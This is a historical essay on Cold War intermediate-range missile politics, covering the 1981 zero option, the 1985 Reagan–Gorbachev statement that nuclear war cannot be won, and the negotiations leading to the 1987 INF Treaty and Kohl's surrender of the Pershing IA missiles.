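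Many West German activists did not want the zero option, because they expected Moscow to refuse it and the talks to stall. The protesters' best claim to influence is therefore that politicians thought of the idea because of them, since the 1979 drafts were already an attempt to manage public feeling.

### Was it meant to be refused?

Some arms control officials later described the proposal as a ploy, and Weinberger's argument in October 1981 supports that view. He said that if the United States gave the zero option a good try and the Soviets rejected it, the Europeans would have "no alternative to modernization". Geiger thinks that Perle and other opponents of arms control liked the proposal because it would produce deadlock. He describes its supporters in 1981 as a "weird coalition" of these opponents and Schmidt's government, which wanted the talks to succeed. Moscow had plenty of reason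 to refuse, since it would have to scrap hundreds of missiles in return for NATO giving up some it had not yet deployed.

Granieri defends Reagan's sincerity. He notes that Reagan had disliked earlier treaties partly because they limited weapons instead of reducing them, and that Weinberger privately said no one he had dealt with detested nuclear weapons more than the president. Kieninger also believes Reagan saw zero as the ideal outcome. According to H-Soz-Kult's report on a conference about the treaty, Granieri called the 1981 offer both genuine and a clever dodge.

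That seems right, because the people behind the offer could have different motives. Reagan could want a world without such missiles while Perle expected the Soviets to refuse. Weinberger's argument for the offer held either way, since acceptance would remove the SS-20s and refusal would make the new missiles easier to justify in Europe. The record does not support the idea that the administration expected an early agreement. Its officials disagreed mainly about whether it was wise to make an offer that Moscow would probably reject.

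The protests made the Soviet Union more likely to refuse the zero option. Soviet leaders hoped that the European movements would stop the American missiles, which would let them keep every SS-20 without conceding anything in return. The public pressure that led to the zero option proposal in 1981 therefore also gave Moscow a reason not to accept it until the missiles had arrived.

### Lutsch's paradox

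If NATO needed the new missiles to tie American security to Europe's, it should have wanted them whatever happened to the SS-20. A NATO report of September 1979, which Lutsch quotes, took this view. It treated the need for the missiles as independent of arms control, which had to be "a complement to, not a substitute for" them. But the public announcement that December ended by saying that NATO would reconsider its requirements "in the light of concrete results reached through negotiations", which left open the possibility that it might need no new missiles at all.

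Lutsch sees an insufficiently understood paradox in the allied governments' position. They had formally decided that the missiles were necessary but lacked the political will to rule out an agreement that would remove all of them. They accepted this risk because they thought such an agreement very unlikely. When one was reached, in his view, it brought NATO closer to a crisis over its survival.

This paradox is hard to explain on purely strategic grounds, because governments that cared only about the military case would have ruled out the zero option. Public opinion explains it more easily. A chancellor could tell voters that he was answering the SS-20, but he could hardly tell them that American missiles would come even if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. Lutsch's evidence is especially useful because he plainly regrets the outcome and so is unlikely to overstate the protesters'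 influence.

### How protest in Bonn reached negotiators in Geneva

In 1988 the American political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other at one level, and at the other each has to get the result accepted at home by a parliament, a party or the public. Putnam called the range of agreements acceptable at home a "win-set". Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap. A small win-set may help a negotiator drive a harder bargain, because he can truthfully say that his parliament will reject anything worse, but it also raises the risk of no agreement.

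The two-level game model does not fit the missile talks very well. It covers the Soviet and American negotiators and the domestic bodies whose approval they needed, the Politburo and the Senate. The West German Bundestag took no part in the talks and had no treaty to ratify, but if it refused to accept the Pershings, the Americans would have little to trade for the SS-20s. Knopf (1993), in *Beyond two-level games*, therefore adds a third level, for military allies and other third parties, and separates three forms of interaction between domestic and international politics. From the missile talks he derives the hypotheses that domestic groups can shape the agenda of a negotiation, and that some forms of interaction tend to produce large changes in the main parties' positions.

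The events of 1981 show how the third level works. Protest spread into Schmidt's own party, and he threatened to resign to keep it in line. The protest also meant that he needed something from Reagan to offer his critics, so Genscher pressed Haig for talks aimed at zero missiles. The German request strengthened one side of an existing argument among American officials, and in November Reagan put a new proposal to Moscow.

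The opening of talks is weaker evidence of the protests' influence than the content of the offer. NATO had promised negotiations in December 1979, before the mass demonstrations began, so protest cannot explain why the United States agreed to them in principle. It better explains why the Reagan administration, which had little enthusiasm for arms control, kept the promise within its first year.

The later American offers show how far the influence went.

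| Date | American missiles | Soviet missiles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981, zero option | None | None | Moscow refuses |
| July 1982, "walk in the woods" | 75 cruise missile launchers, no Pershing IIs | 75 SS-20 launchers in Europe | Both capitals refuse |
| March 1983, interim offer | Fewer than planned | The same number of warheads, counted worldwide | Moscow refuses |

Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator in Geneva, drew up the second deal with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, during a walk in the Jura mountains, without instructions from Washington. It would have kept the Pershings, the missiles that worried Moscow most, out of West Germany. Pentagon officials objected to giving up a fast ballistic missile while the Soviet Union kept some of its own, and Reagan agreed with them. Moscow also rejected the deal. European publics did not know about it at the time,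 so they could not have pushed for it. Pressure from the allies could influence the American position only as far as Reagan and the Pentagon would accept.

News of the deal came out in January 1983, during the West German election campaign, and made Washington look inflexible. On 31 January Genscher raised the idea of an interim solution with Vice President George Bush. The Pentagon wanted to hold to zero and also argued from European opinion, warning in a paper that month that opponents of the missiles would lose interest in the talks if the United States dropped that goal. Reagan's offer at the end of March satisfied both sides by keeping zero as the final aim but accepting equal numbers above it in the meantime.

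Geiger is certain that the West German government wanted this because it was competing with the peace movement for public support and needed to show that Washington would compromise. The private record supports this explanation. In June 1983 protesters in Krefeld cut off the electricity during a ceremony attended by Kohl and Bush, trapped the two men in an underground garage and attacked their motorcade. Two days later Bush wrote to Reagan that they must keep to the schedule but also "do all we can to ease [Kohl's] way". Two more interim offers followed, in September and November, each after Kohl had written to Reagan.

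This is good evidence that protest influenced the American position, since the military balance had not changed between January and March. But Kohl wanted the concessions to make the missiles acceptable, and Bush gave priority to the schedule in his letter. The protesters obtained more flexible offers, but the leaders behind those offers were using them to overcome opposition to the missiles.

### The case for holding firm

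Kohl later called the implementation of the dual-track decision the most important step towards German unification. He wrote in his memoirs that if West Germany had given way, Germany would not have unified and the Warsaw Pact would not have collapsed. The historian Jeffrey Herf argues in *War by Other Means* that the Soviet Union tried to use the missiles and West German opinion to pull West Germany away from its allies, and that Kohl's government stopped it. Becker-Schaum and colleagues also count Herf among the historians who think the peace movement broke a two-decade consensus on security. Cary likewise writes that the dual-track decision, "not the peace movement", led to the reversal of the arms race.

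In Putnam's model, a government's willingness to make a deal depends on what it will get without one, which helps explain why this argument is strong. Before November 1983, Moscow could hope that failed talks would leave it with its SS-20s and NATO with no new missiles. Once the Bundestag had voted, failure meant Pershings in West Germany. The Dutch case also supports the argument, because the Dutch government had in effect offered to refuse its missiles if the Soviet Union merely stopped adding to its own, and the Soviet Union kept adding. If the protesters had won in 1983, the SS-20s would probably have stayed in place for some years.

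Kohl's larger claim goes well beyond this evidence. His firmness first led to a Soviet walkout and more than a year without talks. Moscow accepted the zero option only under a new leader, who had other reasons to want an agreement. Breyman's *Why Movements Matter* makes an equally sweeping claim for the other side, that peace movements rather than Western military spending hastened the end of the Cold War.

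Herf and Cary also take the zero option for granted. NATO's firmness explains why Moscow eventually had a reason to bargain, but not why the United States proposed removing all the missiles. If a determined NATO had faced the SS-20s without an antinuclear public, Schmidt would have had no party revolt to contain, and the allies could have followed their own 1979 report and treated the missiles as necessary in any case. NATO would probably have deployed them and then negotiated over equal numbers, roughly as Haig wanted.

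*Did Protest Matter?* (Geiger and Hansen 2016) gives different answers for the two bodies it examines, the West German government and the Social Democratic Party. The protest movement and the earlier neutron bomb affair changed the party a great deal. Its chairman, Willy Brandt, openly opposed the missiles after Schmidt fell from power, and the party went into opposition with a policy close to that of the protesters. The Greens entered parliament for the first time in March 1983, partly because of the missile issue.

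The protests' effect on the West German government is harder to judge. They pushed Schmidt towards the zero option and Kohl towards the interim offers, but neither chancellor gave up the deployment. Gassert concludes in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace* that the movement "clearly lost the battle" over the missiles but turned the public further towards peace. Kohl's ministers seem to have noticed this shift. When NATO wanted to modernise its short-range nuclear missiles later in the decade, the government judged that it could not put the country through another argument like the one it had won in 1983.

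## The 1985 Reagan–Gorbachev statement on nuclear war

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva two years after the first Pershing missiles reached West Germany. It was the first meeting between American and Soviet leaders in six years. On 21 November 1985 they issued a joint statement saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had been using that sentence since April 1982, when he was trying to talk Americans out of supporting the nuclear freeze. The antinuclear public clearly gave him a reason to say it in 1982, but it is harder to show that saying it changed nuclear policy.

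### Reagan's sentence, 1982–1984

Reagan first used these words in a radio address on Saturday 17 April 1982, the day before Ground Zero Week began. He said that everyone who had governed America in the nuclear age had had to accept the idea, and then told the protesters that he was with them (Reagan Library 1982). He spent much of the address repeating his case against a freeze and arguing for more weapons.

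The sentence was compatible with the build-up. Anyone who believed in deterrence could agree that nobody would win a nuclear war and still argue that each side needed enough weapons to keep the other convinced of it. Reagan therefore gave up nothing by saying it in the spring of 1982. The message also worked well abroad. After he touched on similar themes in the Bundestag that June, the head of the US Information Agency reported that Reagan's understanding of the peace movement's fears was the "most compelling" part of his new image, according to the Boston Review.

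By late 1983 Reagan was pairing the sentence with a more radical idea, the abolition of nuclear weapons. On 11 November he told the Japanese parliament that a nuclear war could never be won, and that "our dream" was to see nuclear weapons "banished from the earth". In his conciliatory speech on the Soviet Union on 16 January 1984, he said he supported "a zero option for all nuclear arms". Nine days later, in his State of the Union address, he spoke directly to the Soviet people and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won.

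His re-election campaign gave him another reason to talk this way. Wirthlin, the pollster who thought fear of war was a serious weakness for Reagan, also found that "peace through strength" did not provide "the credibility we were hoping for". In September, after Mondale attacked him for never having met a Soviet leader, Reagan received the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, at the White House in front of photographers. He then took Gromyko aside and told him that he dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons. The invitation looks like electioneering, but the remark does not, because Reagan made it in private.

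### Protest, conviction or a war scare?

Public pressure best explains the timing of Reagan's first use of the statement, because the nuclear freeze proposal had just reached Congress. Von Hippel (2026), in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, treats the radio address as a response to the "public uprising" against nuclear weapons and gives Reagan credit for it.

But Reagan also believed what he was saying. In the collection edited by Gassert and colleagues, the political scientist Beth Fischer writes that he thought nuclear weapons immoral and called mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that peace depends on each side's ability to destroy the other, "the craziest thing I ever heard of". By one count he called for eliminating nuclear arsenals about 150 times as president, but a president with a worried electorate has every reason to do so in public. His private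 actions are stronger evidence. In 1981, before most politicians had heard of the freeze, he drafted a personal letter to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, about a world without nuclear weapons. Haig, then secretary of state, thought it naive and advised him not to send it. In late 1983 Shultz wrote him a paper defending mutual assured destruction, but admitted that the paper had "little real impact".

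Fischer's earlier book, *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), argued that Reagan's policy towards Moscow turned around in January 1984, largely because a war scare the previous autumn had frightened him. From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some Soviet forces went on higher alert, apparently in case the exercise was cover for a real attack. Historians still argue about how alarmed the Soviet leaders were. In the later chapter, Fischer instead emphasizes continuity, arguing that Reagan saw the build-up, the SDI missile shield and the treaties all as steps towards abolishing nuclear weapons.

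The dates support her second view. Reagan had first used the sentence nineteen months before Able Archer, so the exercise cannot have produced it, and he spoke in Tokyo on the exercise's last day, before he could have known much about the Soviet reaction. Nor does Able Archer explain the decision to seek talks. Jack Matlock, who wrote the January speech, was recruited to the National Security Council staff before the exercise and learned then that "the president's decided it's time to negotiate". Shultz gave a more ordinary reason for the speech, which was that after the failed missile talks and the European demonstrations, "we could not leave matters as they stood".

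The scare may still have affected Reagan's tone. On 18 November 1983 he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them, and he tried to do that in his January speech. Matlock says he considered what Moscow could accept when he drafted it.

The three explanations account for different things. Protest explains why Reagan said the sentence in April 1982, and conviction explains why he kept it and added abolition to it. Able Archer at most made him more eager to say such things to the Soviet Union as well as to his own voters. Conviction has a weakness as an explanation of the sentence itself, because the sentence does not call for abolition, and most of his advisers could accept it even though they opposed abolition.

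### Who proposed it at Geneva

As far as the documents show, the Soviet side proposed the sentence for the joint statement. On 11 November 1985, eight days before the summit, a Soviet diplomat gave the State Department a ten-page draft communiqué that already contained Reagan's words. The draft is in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron November 1985 (4)*. An American suggestion may have prompted the draft, since it refers at one point to a "U.S. list" of joint projects, and Gorbachev later said Moscow had once thought Washington had agreed to a communiqué.

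The Americans resisted having any joint document. Matlock recommended that they "sit on" the Soviet draft. The Defense Intelligence Agency warned that Moscow would propose new "principles" for preventing nuclear war to get the United States to give up SDI, and Weinberger asked for the warning to go to the president. *Cold War Termination* reports that Weinberger had opposed holding the summit. At the last formal session, Reagan told Gorbachev that he disliked documents officials had prepared in advance, according to the US State Department's *Cold War* (1985), the American record of that meeting.

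Gorbachev said at the same session that he did not insist on a statement but did not want one that merely listed minor agreements. After dinner that evening, he said it would be better to have no document than an "anemic" one, according to the US State Department's *After dinner conversation between President Reagan and Mr. Gorbachev* (1985). By then Reagan had allowed Shultz to negotiate. In *Cold War*, an extract from his memoirs, Shultz recalls that people in Washington who had "most vehemently attacked" the idea now wanted to join the drafting team, which included Perle.

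Rozanne Ridgway of the State Department and Aleksandr Bessmertnykh of the Soviet foreign ministry worked through the night, and a dispute over airline routes and cultural exchanges nearly stopped them. Shultz mentions no argument over the sentence on nuclear war, which he describes as "right out of an earlier Reagan speech". However, the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* says that no formal record of their talks was found, so we cannot be sure that nobody argued over it.

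The final text, published by the Reagan Library (1985), shows what happened to the Soviet proposals around it.

| Subject | Soviet draft, 11 November | Joint statement, 21 November |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The two countries will base their relations on the fact that it cannot be won | The two sides have agreed that it cannot be won |
| Military superiority | "Consequently", neither will seek it | Neither will seek it |
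| Each other's security interests | Neither will infringe them | Nothing |
| Existing limits on long-range weapons | Each side notes its policy of not undercutting them | Nothing |
| The ABM Treaty of 1972 | Both will strictly abide by it | Nothing |

In the draft, the sentence was a premise that was meant to lead to restraint. The Americans accepted it, along with a general promise about superiority, but kept out the commitments that might have restricted a weapon. When Shultz told Georgi Korniyenko, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, that the statement had come from a lot of give and take, Korniyenko answered, "Yes, and we did all the giving."

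The two leaders wanted different things from the statement. Gorbachev had hoped Reagan would recommit to SALT II and to the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty, which would have blocked SDI. According to the National Security Archive's *To the Geneva Summit* (2005), Gorbachev got neither, and at home he emphasised the sentence on nuclear war and played down the disagreements. The Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, called the shared understanding "extremely important" in a resolution preserved by DTIC, an American defence archive. Reagan could easily agree to the sentence because it was his own. He told Americans that he had held on to SDI and pressed Gorbachev on human rights.

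### What the words changed

The sentence did not change the plans for using nuclear weapons. Six weeks after the radio address, The New York Times reported that, under a secret Pentagon planning document, the United States "must prevail" in a nuclear war. Reagan had signed a similar directive in October 1981. It stayed in force until 1997, twelve years after Geneva, when Bill Clinton replaced it with one that reportedly dropped the aim of winning a long nuclear war. Officials could make a serious argument that an enemy is best deterred by knowing it would lose, which let them agree with the sentence and go on planning as before.

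Weapons programmes continued too. In his *Radio Address to the Nation on Production of the MX Missile*, Reagan had asked for money for the missile to restore the balance "particularly in nuclear weapons". The first MX missiles went on alert in 1986. That November the United States deliberately exceeded the limits in SALT II, one of the agreements the Soviet draft had asked both sides not to undercut. Work on SDI continued, and the Soviet Union kept deploying new missiles.

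The statement's passages on specific weapons were more useful to the negotiators than its line about nuclear war. In those passages, the two leaders endorsed the principle of cutting strategic arms by half, "appropriately applied", and the idea of an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles. Shultz took the idea of an interim agreement as the first sign that a separate treaty might cover the missiles in Europe. The statement could have included both ideas without the line about nuclear war.

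### How a phrase can bind the person who says it

When a politician says something to please an audience, other people can hold him to it, even if he never meant it. Critics can quote the statement, foreign governments can write it into documents, and officials who like the policy can use it against colleagues who do not. At some point, taking the statement back would hurt him more than acting on it. Political scientists call this rhetorical entrapment.

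The Soviet drafters appear to have tried to attach obligations to a sentence that an American president could hardly refuse to sign. The attempt mostly failed because the Americans could accept the sentence and strike out the obligations.

There is better evidence that Reagan's wider talk of abolition constrained his own government. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by 2000. Two days later, the Boston Review reports, Shultz told the State Department's arms control officials to start working out what a world without nuclear weapons would mean. He knew that many of them opposed the goal, but he said the president disagreed with them, "and he has said so on several very public occasions". Shultz also called the issue "a political hot button". Later that year some advisers opposed the meeting at Reykjavik. Donald Regan, the White House chief of staff, recalled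 that Reagan "had been speaking out vigorously on disarmament", so putting Gorbachev off could have had "incalculable consequences in terms of world opinion".

In both cases, officials who doubted a policy had to go along with it partly because Reagan had committed himself in public. Reagan seems to have meant what he said, so his words did not trap him, and they had no visible effect on subjects where he did not want to compromise, such as SDI. Both examples concern his calls for abolition rather than the sentence he and Gorbachev signed, for which the evidence is weaker. Shultz says the two leaders cited that sentence "again and again" in later meetings, and according to Alpha History, they called it their "solemn conviction" at their 1988 Moscow summit. Repeating it made it awkward for either government to talk about winning a nuclear war, but the sentence did not specify how many weapons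 they should keep.

The public influenced the statement indirectly. Without a freeze campaign, Reagan would probably still have said something similar eventually, but he would have had less reason to say it so early and so often, and his officials would have had less reason to worry about what the world would think if he backed away.

### The sentence since the Cold War

Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed the sentence when they met in Geneva in June 2021, as the Konrad Adenauer Foundation notes, and Putin and Xi Jinping also reaffirmed it. On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France included it in a joint statement, the first time all five had endorsed it together. They added that nuclear weapons, while they exist, should serve to deter aggression and prevent war. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Putin ordered his nuclear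 forces onto a special alert.

The European Leadership Network's *A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought* credits the original statement with having "paved the way" for the treaties that followed. It also says that Reagan and Gorbachev first made the statement in 1985, which leaves out Reagan's earlier radio address and the protesters he was speaking to. A comparison with 2022 suggests that the words themselves contributed little to the treaties. The two leaders wanted cuts, and they issued the 1985 statement after several years of mass protest, along with instructions to speed up negotiations. When five governments repeated the words in 2022, there were no comparable talks under way and no comparable protest movement.

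American and Russian conduct in 2025 and 2026 has had little to do with the 1985 statement. In October 2025 Donald Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to resume nuclear testing on an equal basis with other countries. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026. Von Hippel points out that the United States could double its deployed warheads fairly quickly by loading reserve warheads onto its existing missiles, and a commission set up by Congress recommended in 2023 that it prepare to load some or all of them. The Council for a Livable World's *Reagan on Nuclear War*, a campaign page, still quotes the statement and argues that it should "dictate all policy choices" about American nuclear weapons.

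## The INF Treaty of 1987

The Geneva statement removed no missiles, but two years later, on 8 December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington and agreed to scrap all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. This was a wider version of the zero option that Moscow had refused in 1981. Gorbachev made most of the concessions that led to the treaty, so how much the public influenced it depends largely on why he made them. Helmut Kohl also had to make a concession, and there is better evidence that the public influenced him.

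### What the two countries destroyed

By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles, including 654 SS-20s, and the United States had destroyed 846, including its Pershing IIs. According to Gassert and colleagues, these missiles made up only 3 to 4 per cent of the nuclear arsenals at the time. The treaty left out missiles launched from aircraft and ships, as well as the British and French forces. It also allowed each side to remove the warhead before destroying a missile. In 1990 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that the Pershing II's warhead was about to return to Europe inside a new bomb.

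The inspections were a bigger break with the past than the cuts. In 1963, a dispute over a handful of inspections a year had helped prevent a comprehensive test ban. In March 1987, the Soviet Union proposed inspections at any time and place, which was more than the Americans themselves would accept. Geiger reports that Shultz told the NATO allies to expect twenty inspections a year for the first three years and fifteen a year for the next five.

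### How Moscow came to accept zero

Gorbachev's January 1986 plan to abolish all nuclear weapons would have removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe in its first stage. In the collection by Gassert and colleagues, Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton show that the plan came from the Soviet General Staff, the military's planning headquarters, rather than from Gorbachev's reform-minded advisers.

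The officers had military reasons for the plan. Soviet doctrine called for armies to advance 150 kilometres a day across Europe, but studies in 1968 and 1972 had found that they could not manage even 50 on a nuclear battlefield, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. Without nuclear weapons, the Warsaw Pact's larger conventional forces would count for more. The officers also thought Washington would almost certainly refuse. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously than they did. His spokesman, Andrei Grachev, believed Gorbachev used it to trap his generals into supporting deep cuts.

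At Reykjavik in October 1986 the two leaders agreed in outline to remove these missiles from Europe and to keep 100 warheads each elsewhere. They also talked about abolishing all nuclear weapons within ten years. But Gorbachev would agree to any of this only if Reagan accepted limits on SDI, his missile shield. Reagan refused, and they went home without an agreement. Over the next nine months Gorbachev gave up one condition after another.

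| Date | What Moscow conceded | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| October 1986 | British and French missiles would not count | Part of a package that also limited SDI |
| February 1987 | A missile treaty need not wait for limits on SDI | An adviser had urged it three days before the announcement |
| April 1987 | Missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres would go too | Shultz was in Moscow and threatened to match any that stayed |
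| July 1987 | The last 100 warheads, in Asia, would also go | Moscow hoped this would help West Germany to give up its own missiles |

Diplomats called the April offer the "double zero" because it would eliminate a second, shorter-range class of missiles as well as the first. NATO had asked only for limits on the shorter-range missiles. The Soviet Union had far more of them, so it would again have to give up more.

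Soviet generals were angriest about the Oka, a new missile known in the West as the SS-23. They had tested it only to 400 kilometres, less than the minimum range the treaty covered. Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to scrap it anyway. They kept Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, out of the talks with Shultz until they had agreed. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". In May a young West German, Mathias Rust, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, which gave Gorbachev an excuse to replace Sokolov.

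The generals' complaint was weaker than it looked. Soviet papers prepared for a meeting in October 1987 put the range of a modified Oka at up to 600 kilometres and recommended not telling the Americans. Even so, Gorbachev had overruled the military on a weapon it prized. If he had only wanted to remove the Pershings while conceding as little as possible, he would have bargained harder.

Reagan was also under pressure to reach an agreement. In late 1986 Americans learned that his staff had sold arms to Iran and passed the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua, against the orders of Congress. The scandal left him looking either dishonest or incompetent. Granieri thinks it helped make the treaty possible, because Reagan badly needed a success. This pressure was domestic, but it did not come from the antinuclear public.

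### Why Gorbachev dropped his condition on SDI

The February 1987 decision made a separate treaty possible, and it is the Soviet decision with the best evidence of public influence. According to Chernyaev's notes, Gorbachev presented it as a response to world opinion when the Politburo approved it on 26 February. But he had just received different advice in private.

On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest allies, sent him a memorandum about American politics. Yakovlev pointed to the strength of the Republican right and the approaching presidential election. He argued that if Gorbachev wanted a treaty on long-range weapons while Reagan was still in office, he had to sign one on intermediate-range missiles soon. Savranskaya and Blanton think this argument, which did not depend on the protests against the missiles, persuaded Gorbachev.

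The memorandum makes Gorbachev's argument in the Politburo notes look more like one he chose to persuade his colleagues. It does not refute the notes, since he could have had both reasons.

Neither document explains why Gorbachev no longer thought SDI was dangerous enough to hold up everything else. He had told the Politburo to "stop being afraid of SDI" in March 1986, but seven months later he let it wreck the Reykjavik meeting. Scientists did much to change his mind eventually. Two Soviet physicists who advised him, Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, argued that the Soviet Union could defeat a space-based shield with countermeasures that cost much less than the shield itself.

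Outsiders made the same case. In February 1987 Gorbachev held an international forum on nuclear disarmament in Moscow and let Andrei Sakharov speak. Sakharov, a physicist and dissident, had just returned from seven years of internal exile. He urged a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles and called SDI "a Maginot Line in space", after the French fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940.

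Von Hippel, an American physicist, had visited Sakharov's flat the night before with Jeremy Stone, the president of the Federation of American Scientists. Stone predicted that SDI would collapse of its own weight. The KGB recorded the conversation and translated it for Gorbachev. Von Hippel knows this because the political scientist Matthew Evangelista later gave him the transcript.

Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) argues that networks like this one changed Soviet policy. Scientists and physicians from both sides had been meeting for decades, and they brought ideas about arms control to Soviet officials. The centralised Soviet system made it hard for outsiders to be heard, but a leader who listened to them could act quickly without having to persuade a parliament. In July 1986, for example, Velikhov let an American environmental group set up earthquake sensors around the Soviet nuclear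 test site in Kazakhstan, which made accepting foreign inspectors at missile bases a smaller step.

The transcript proves that the argument was available to Gorbachev, but not that he acted on it. Some writers credit Sakharov's speech with breaking the deadlock, but Savranskaya and Blanton say that the Soviet documents point to other people. The scientists were also a small group of experts with unusual access, who belonged to the antinuclear public in the sense that Norman Cousins did in 1963. Their influence is weak evidence about whether Gorbachev cared about the crowds in Bonn and Amsterdam.

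Gorbachev explained the treaty in terms of security. In his memoirs he wrote of a "pistol held to our head". He had used almost the same image in private on 4 October 1986, while preparing for Reykjavik, when he called the Pershing II "a gun pressed to our temple". This makes it less likely that the remark in his memoirs was a later justification. NATO finished deploying the Pershings that autumn.

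Soviet officials said the missile gave five to eight minutes of warning, while NATO's experts said fifteen to twenty. The estimates apparently differed because Soviet equipment needed about ten minutes to confirm a launch, which left Moscow less time than NATO's figures implied.

Gorbachev may not have expected an attack at all. On 18 January 1986 Chernyaev wrote in his diary that Gorbachev had recognised that "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". This is compatible with the earlier remark if Gorbachev was worried about a false alarm, in which elderly leaders would have a few minutes to decide whether the radar was right.

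The Pershings therefore explain why Gorbachev wanted this treaty, but not why he dropped the condition in February, since they were no more threatening then than at Reykjavik. Yakovlev's calendar and the scientists' advice explain the timing better, so world opinion deserves somewhat less credit than the Politburo notes seem to suggest.

### Soviet decline and the case for deployment

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth make the strongest economic case in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000). They start with the Soviet Union's relative decline: its growth had slowed sharply by the late 1970s, while it was still competing with an alliance of much richer states. They put defence at 15 to 20 per cent of Soviet output in the early 1980s, several times the share in most Western countries. The technological gap was also widening, because Western companies were spreading research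 and production across borders and the Soviet Union was largely shut out.

On this view, Gorbachev's "new thinking" was mostly a response to these conditions. Leaders of a country that can no longer afford a rivalry look for ways to end it and find ideas that justify doing so. Even conservatives in Moscow had no convincing plan for carrying on as before. Wittner's evidence that Gorbachev borrowed ideas from the peace movement would then matter less, because material decline had made him receptive to them.

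A good deal of evidence fits an economic explanation. The Soviet Union, the poorer side, gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Chernyaev wrote in his diary in January 1986 that Gorbachev meant to free the country from the burden of the arms race. General Lee Denson, who ran the arms control staff at the Pentagon, says in Harvard Griffin GSAS's *How the US and Soviet Union Pulled Back from the Brink* that Gorbachev also wanted to leave Eastern Europe because the occupation was "bankrupting them".

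The treaty saved very little money. The Soviet Union had already paid for the missiles, and the Oka missiles were expensive to destroy. Cutting the army and long-range forces would have saved more, but the treaty did not cover them. Economic decline gave Gorbachev a reason to want better relations with the West, and the treaty was a way to get them. But decline is a much weaker explanation for why he agreed to eliminate the missiles when equal numbers on each side would have served the same purpose.

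The military version of the realist case holds more specifically that the missile deployment of 1983 made an agreement possible. Kohl told his party's executive in May 1987 that without the deployment there could have been no zero option to agree on. Kieninger likewise credits it with bringing Moscow back to negotiations. In November 1984 the Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, wrote to Reagan to propose new negotiations, and the two sides resumed talks the following March.

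This gives the deployment too much credit for the talks, since the Soviet Union had walked out because of it. Kohl's point about the bargain is much stronger. Denson thought that the treaty was militarily "a bad deal for the US" and that the Soviets were delighted to trade SS-20s for weapons that frightened them. He rates the SS-20 lower than did some of the Soviet officers who built their plans around it, but his complaint still supports Kohl because it implies that NATO had something Moscow badly wanted removed. Savranskaya and Blanton say that the Soviet military, despite its anger about the Oka, supported the treaty because it removed the Pershings.

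Thomas Risse-Kappen tested the broader claim in *Did "Peace through Strength" End the Cold War?* (1991). The missile talks should be an easy case for the claim, since NATO made a threat, carried it out and then got what it had asked for. He found that the claim explains only part of the result. If Western pressure had been enough, Moscow should have made concessions when NATO applied it. Instead, from 1983 to 1985, Moscow left the talks and deployed more missiles. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later wrote that "Reagan's belligerence backfired". Moscow changed its position under Gorbachev, whose new thinking had domestic sources, and the proposal he accepted owed a good deal to the West European left.

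The double zero also counts against the simple theory, because a government yielding to pressure gives up what the other side demands, and Gorbachev offered more. But Risse-Kappen's test does not show that the deployment was unnecessary. He argues that pressure cannot explain the treaty without Gorbachev, and Gorbachev quite possibly could not have got the treaty past his generals without the Pershings.

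### Kohl gives up the Pershing IA

By the summer of 1987 the main obstacle left in Europe was 72 ageing West German Pershing IA missiles, which had a range of about 720 kilometres. West Germany owned the missiles, and the United States kept their warheads. In late April the Soviet Union began to insist that the missiles be removed. NATO replied that the talks covered only Soviet and American missiles, and on 4 June Kohl told the Bundestag that the Pershing IAs were not part of any deal. On 26 August he announced that he would dismantle them if the superpowers ratified and carried out the treaty.

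Kohl wanted to keep the Pershing IA partly because it gave a country without nuclear weapons of its own a share in NATO's deterrent. Once the longer-range missiles were gone, most of the land-based nuclear weapons left in West Germany would have ranges so short that they could explode only in West or East Germany. His conservative allies expected this to leave the country more exposed than its partners. The public saw the same danger, which a popular saying summed up as "the shorter the missiles, the deader the Germans," but took it as a reason to give up the Pershing IA.

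Gassert argues that Kohl was yielding mainly to opinion at home, though he appeared to be yielding to the superpowers. In September 1983, 53 per cent of West Germans felt threatened by the East, but in September 1987, 63 per cent said there was no such threat. In May 1987, only 18 per cent thought nuclear weapons were still necessary to deter the Soviet Union, while 57 per cent thought conventional weapons would be enough.

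Voters had also begun to punish Kohl's party. The Christian Democrats lost ground in the federal election of January 1987, while their coalition partners, the Free Democrats, gained. Foreign Minister Genscher, a Free Democrat, had made himself the government's champion of disarmament. In May, during a public quarrel over the double zero, the Christian Democrats lost their absolute majority in Kohl's home state of Rhineland-Palatinate. Kohl admitted to his party's executive that the quarrel had contributed to the loss. He accepted the double zero on 1 June but tried to keep the Pershing IA out of it. By then the Free Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens together had enough seats to outvote him.

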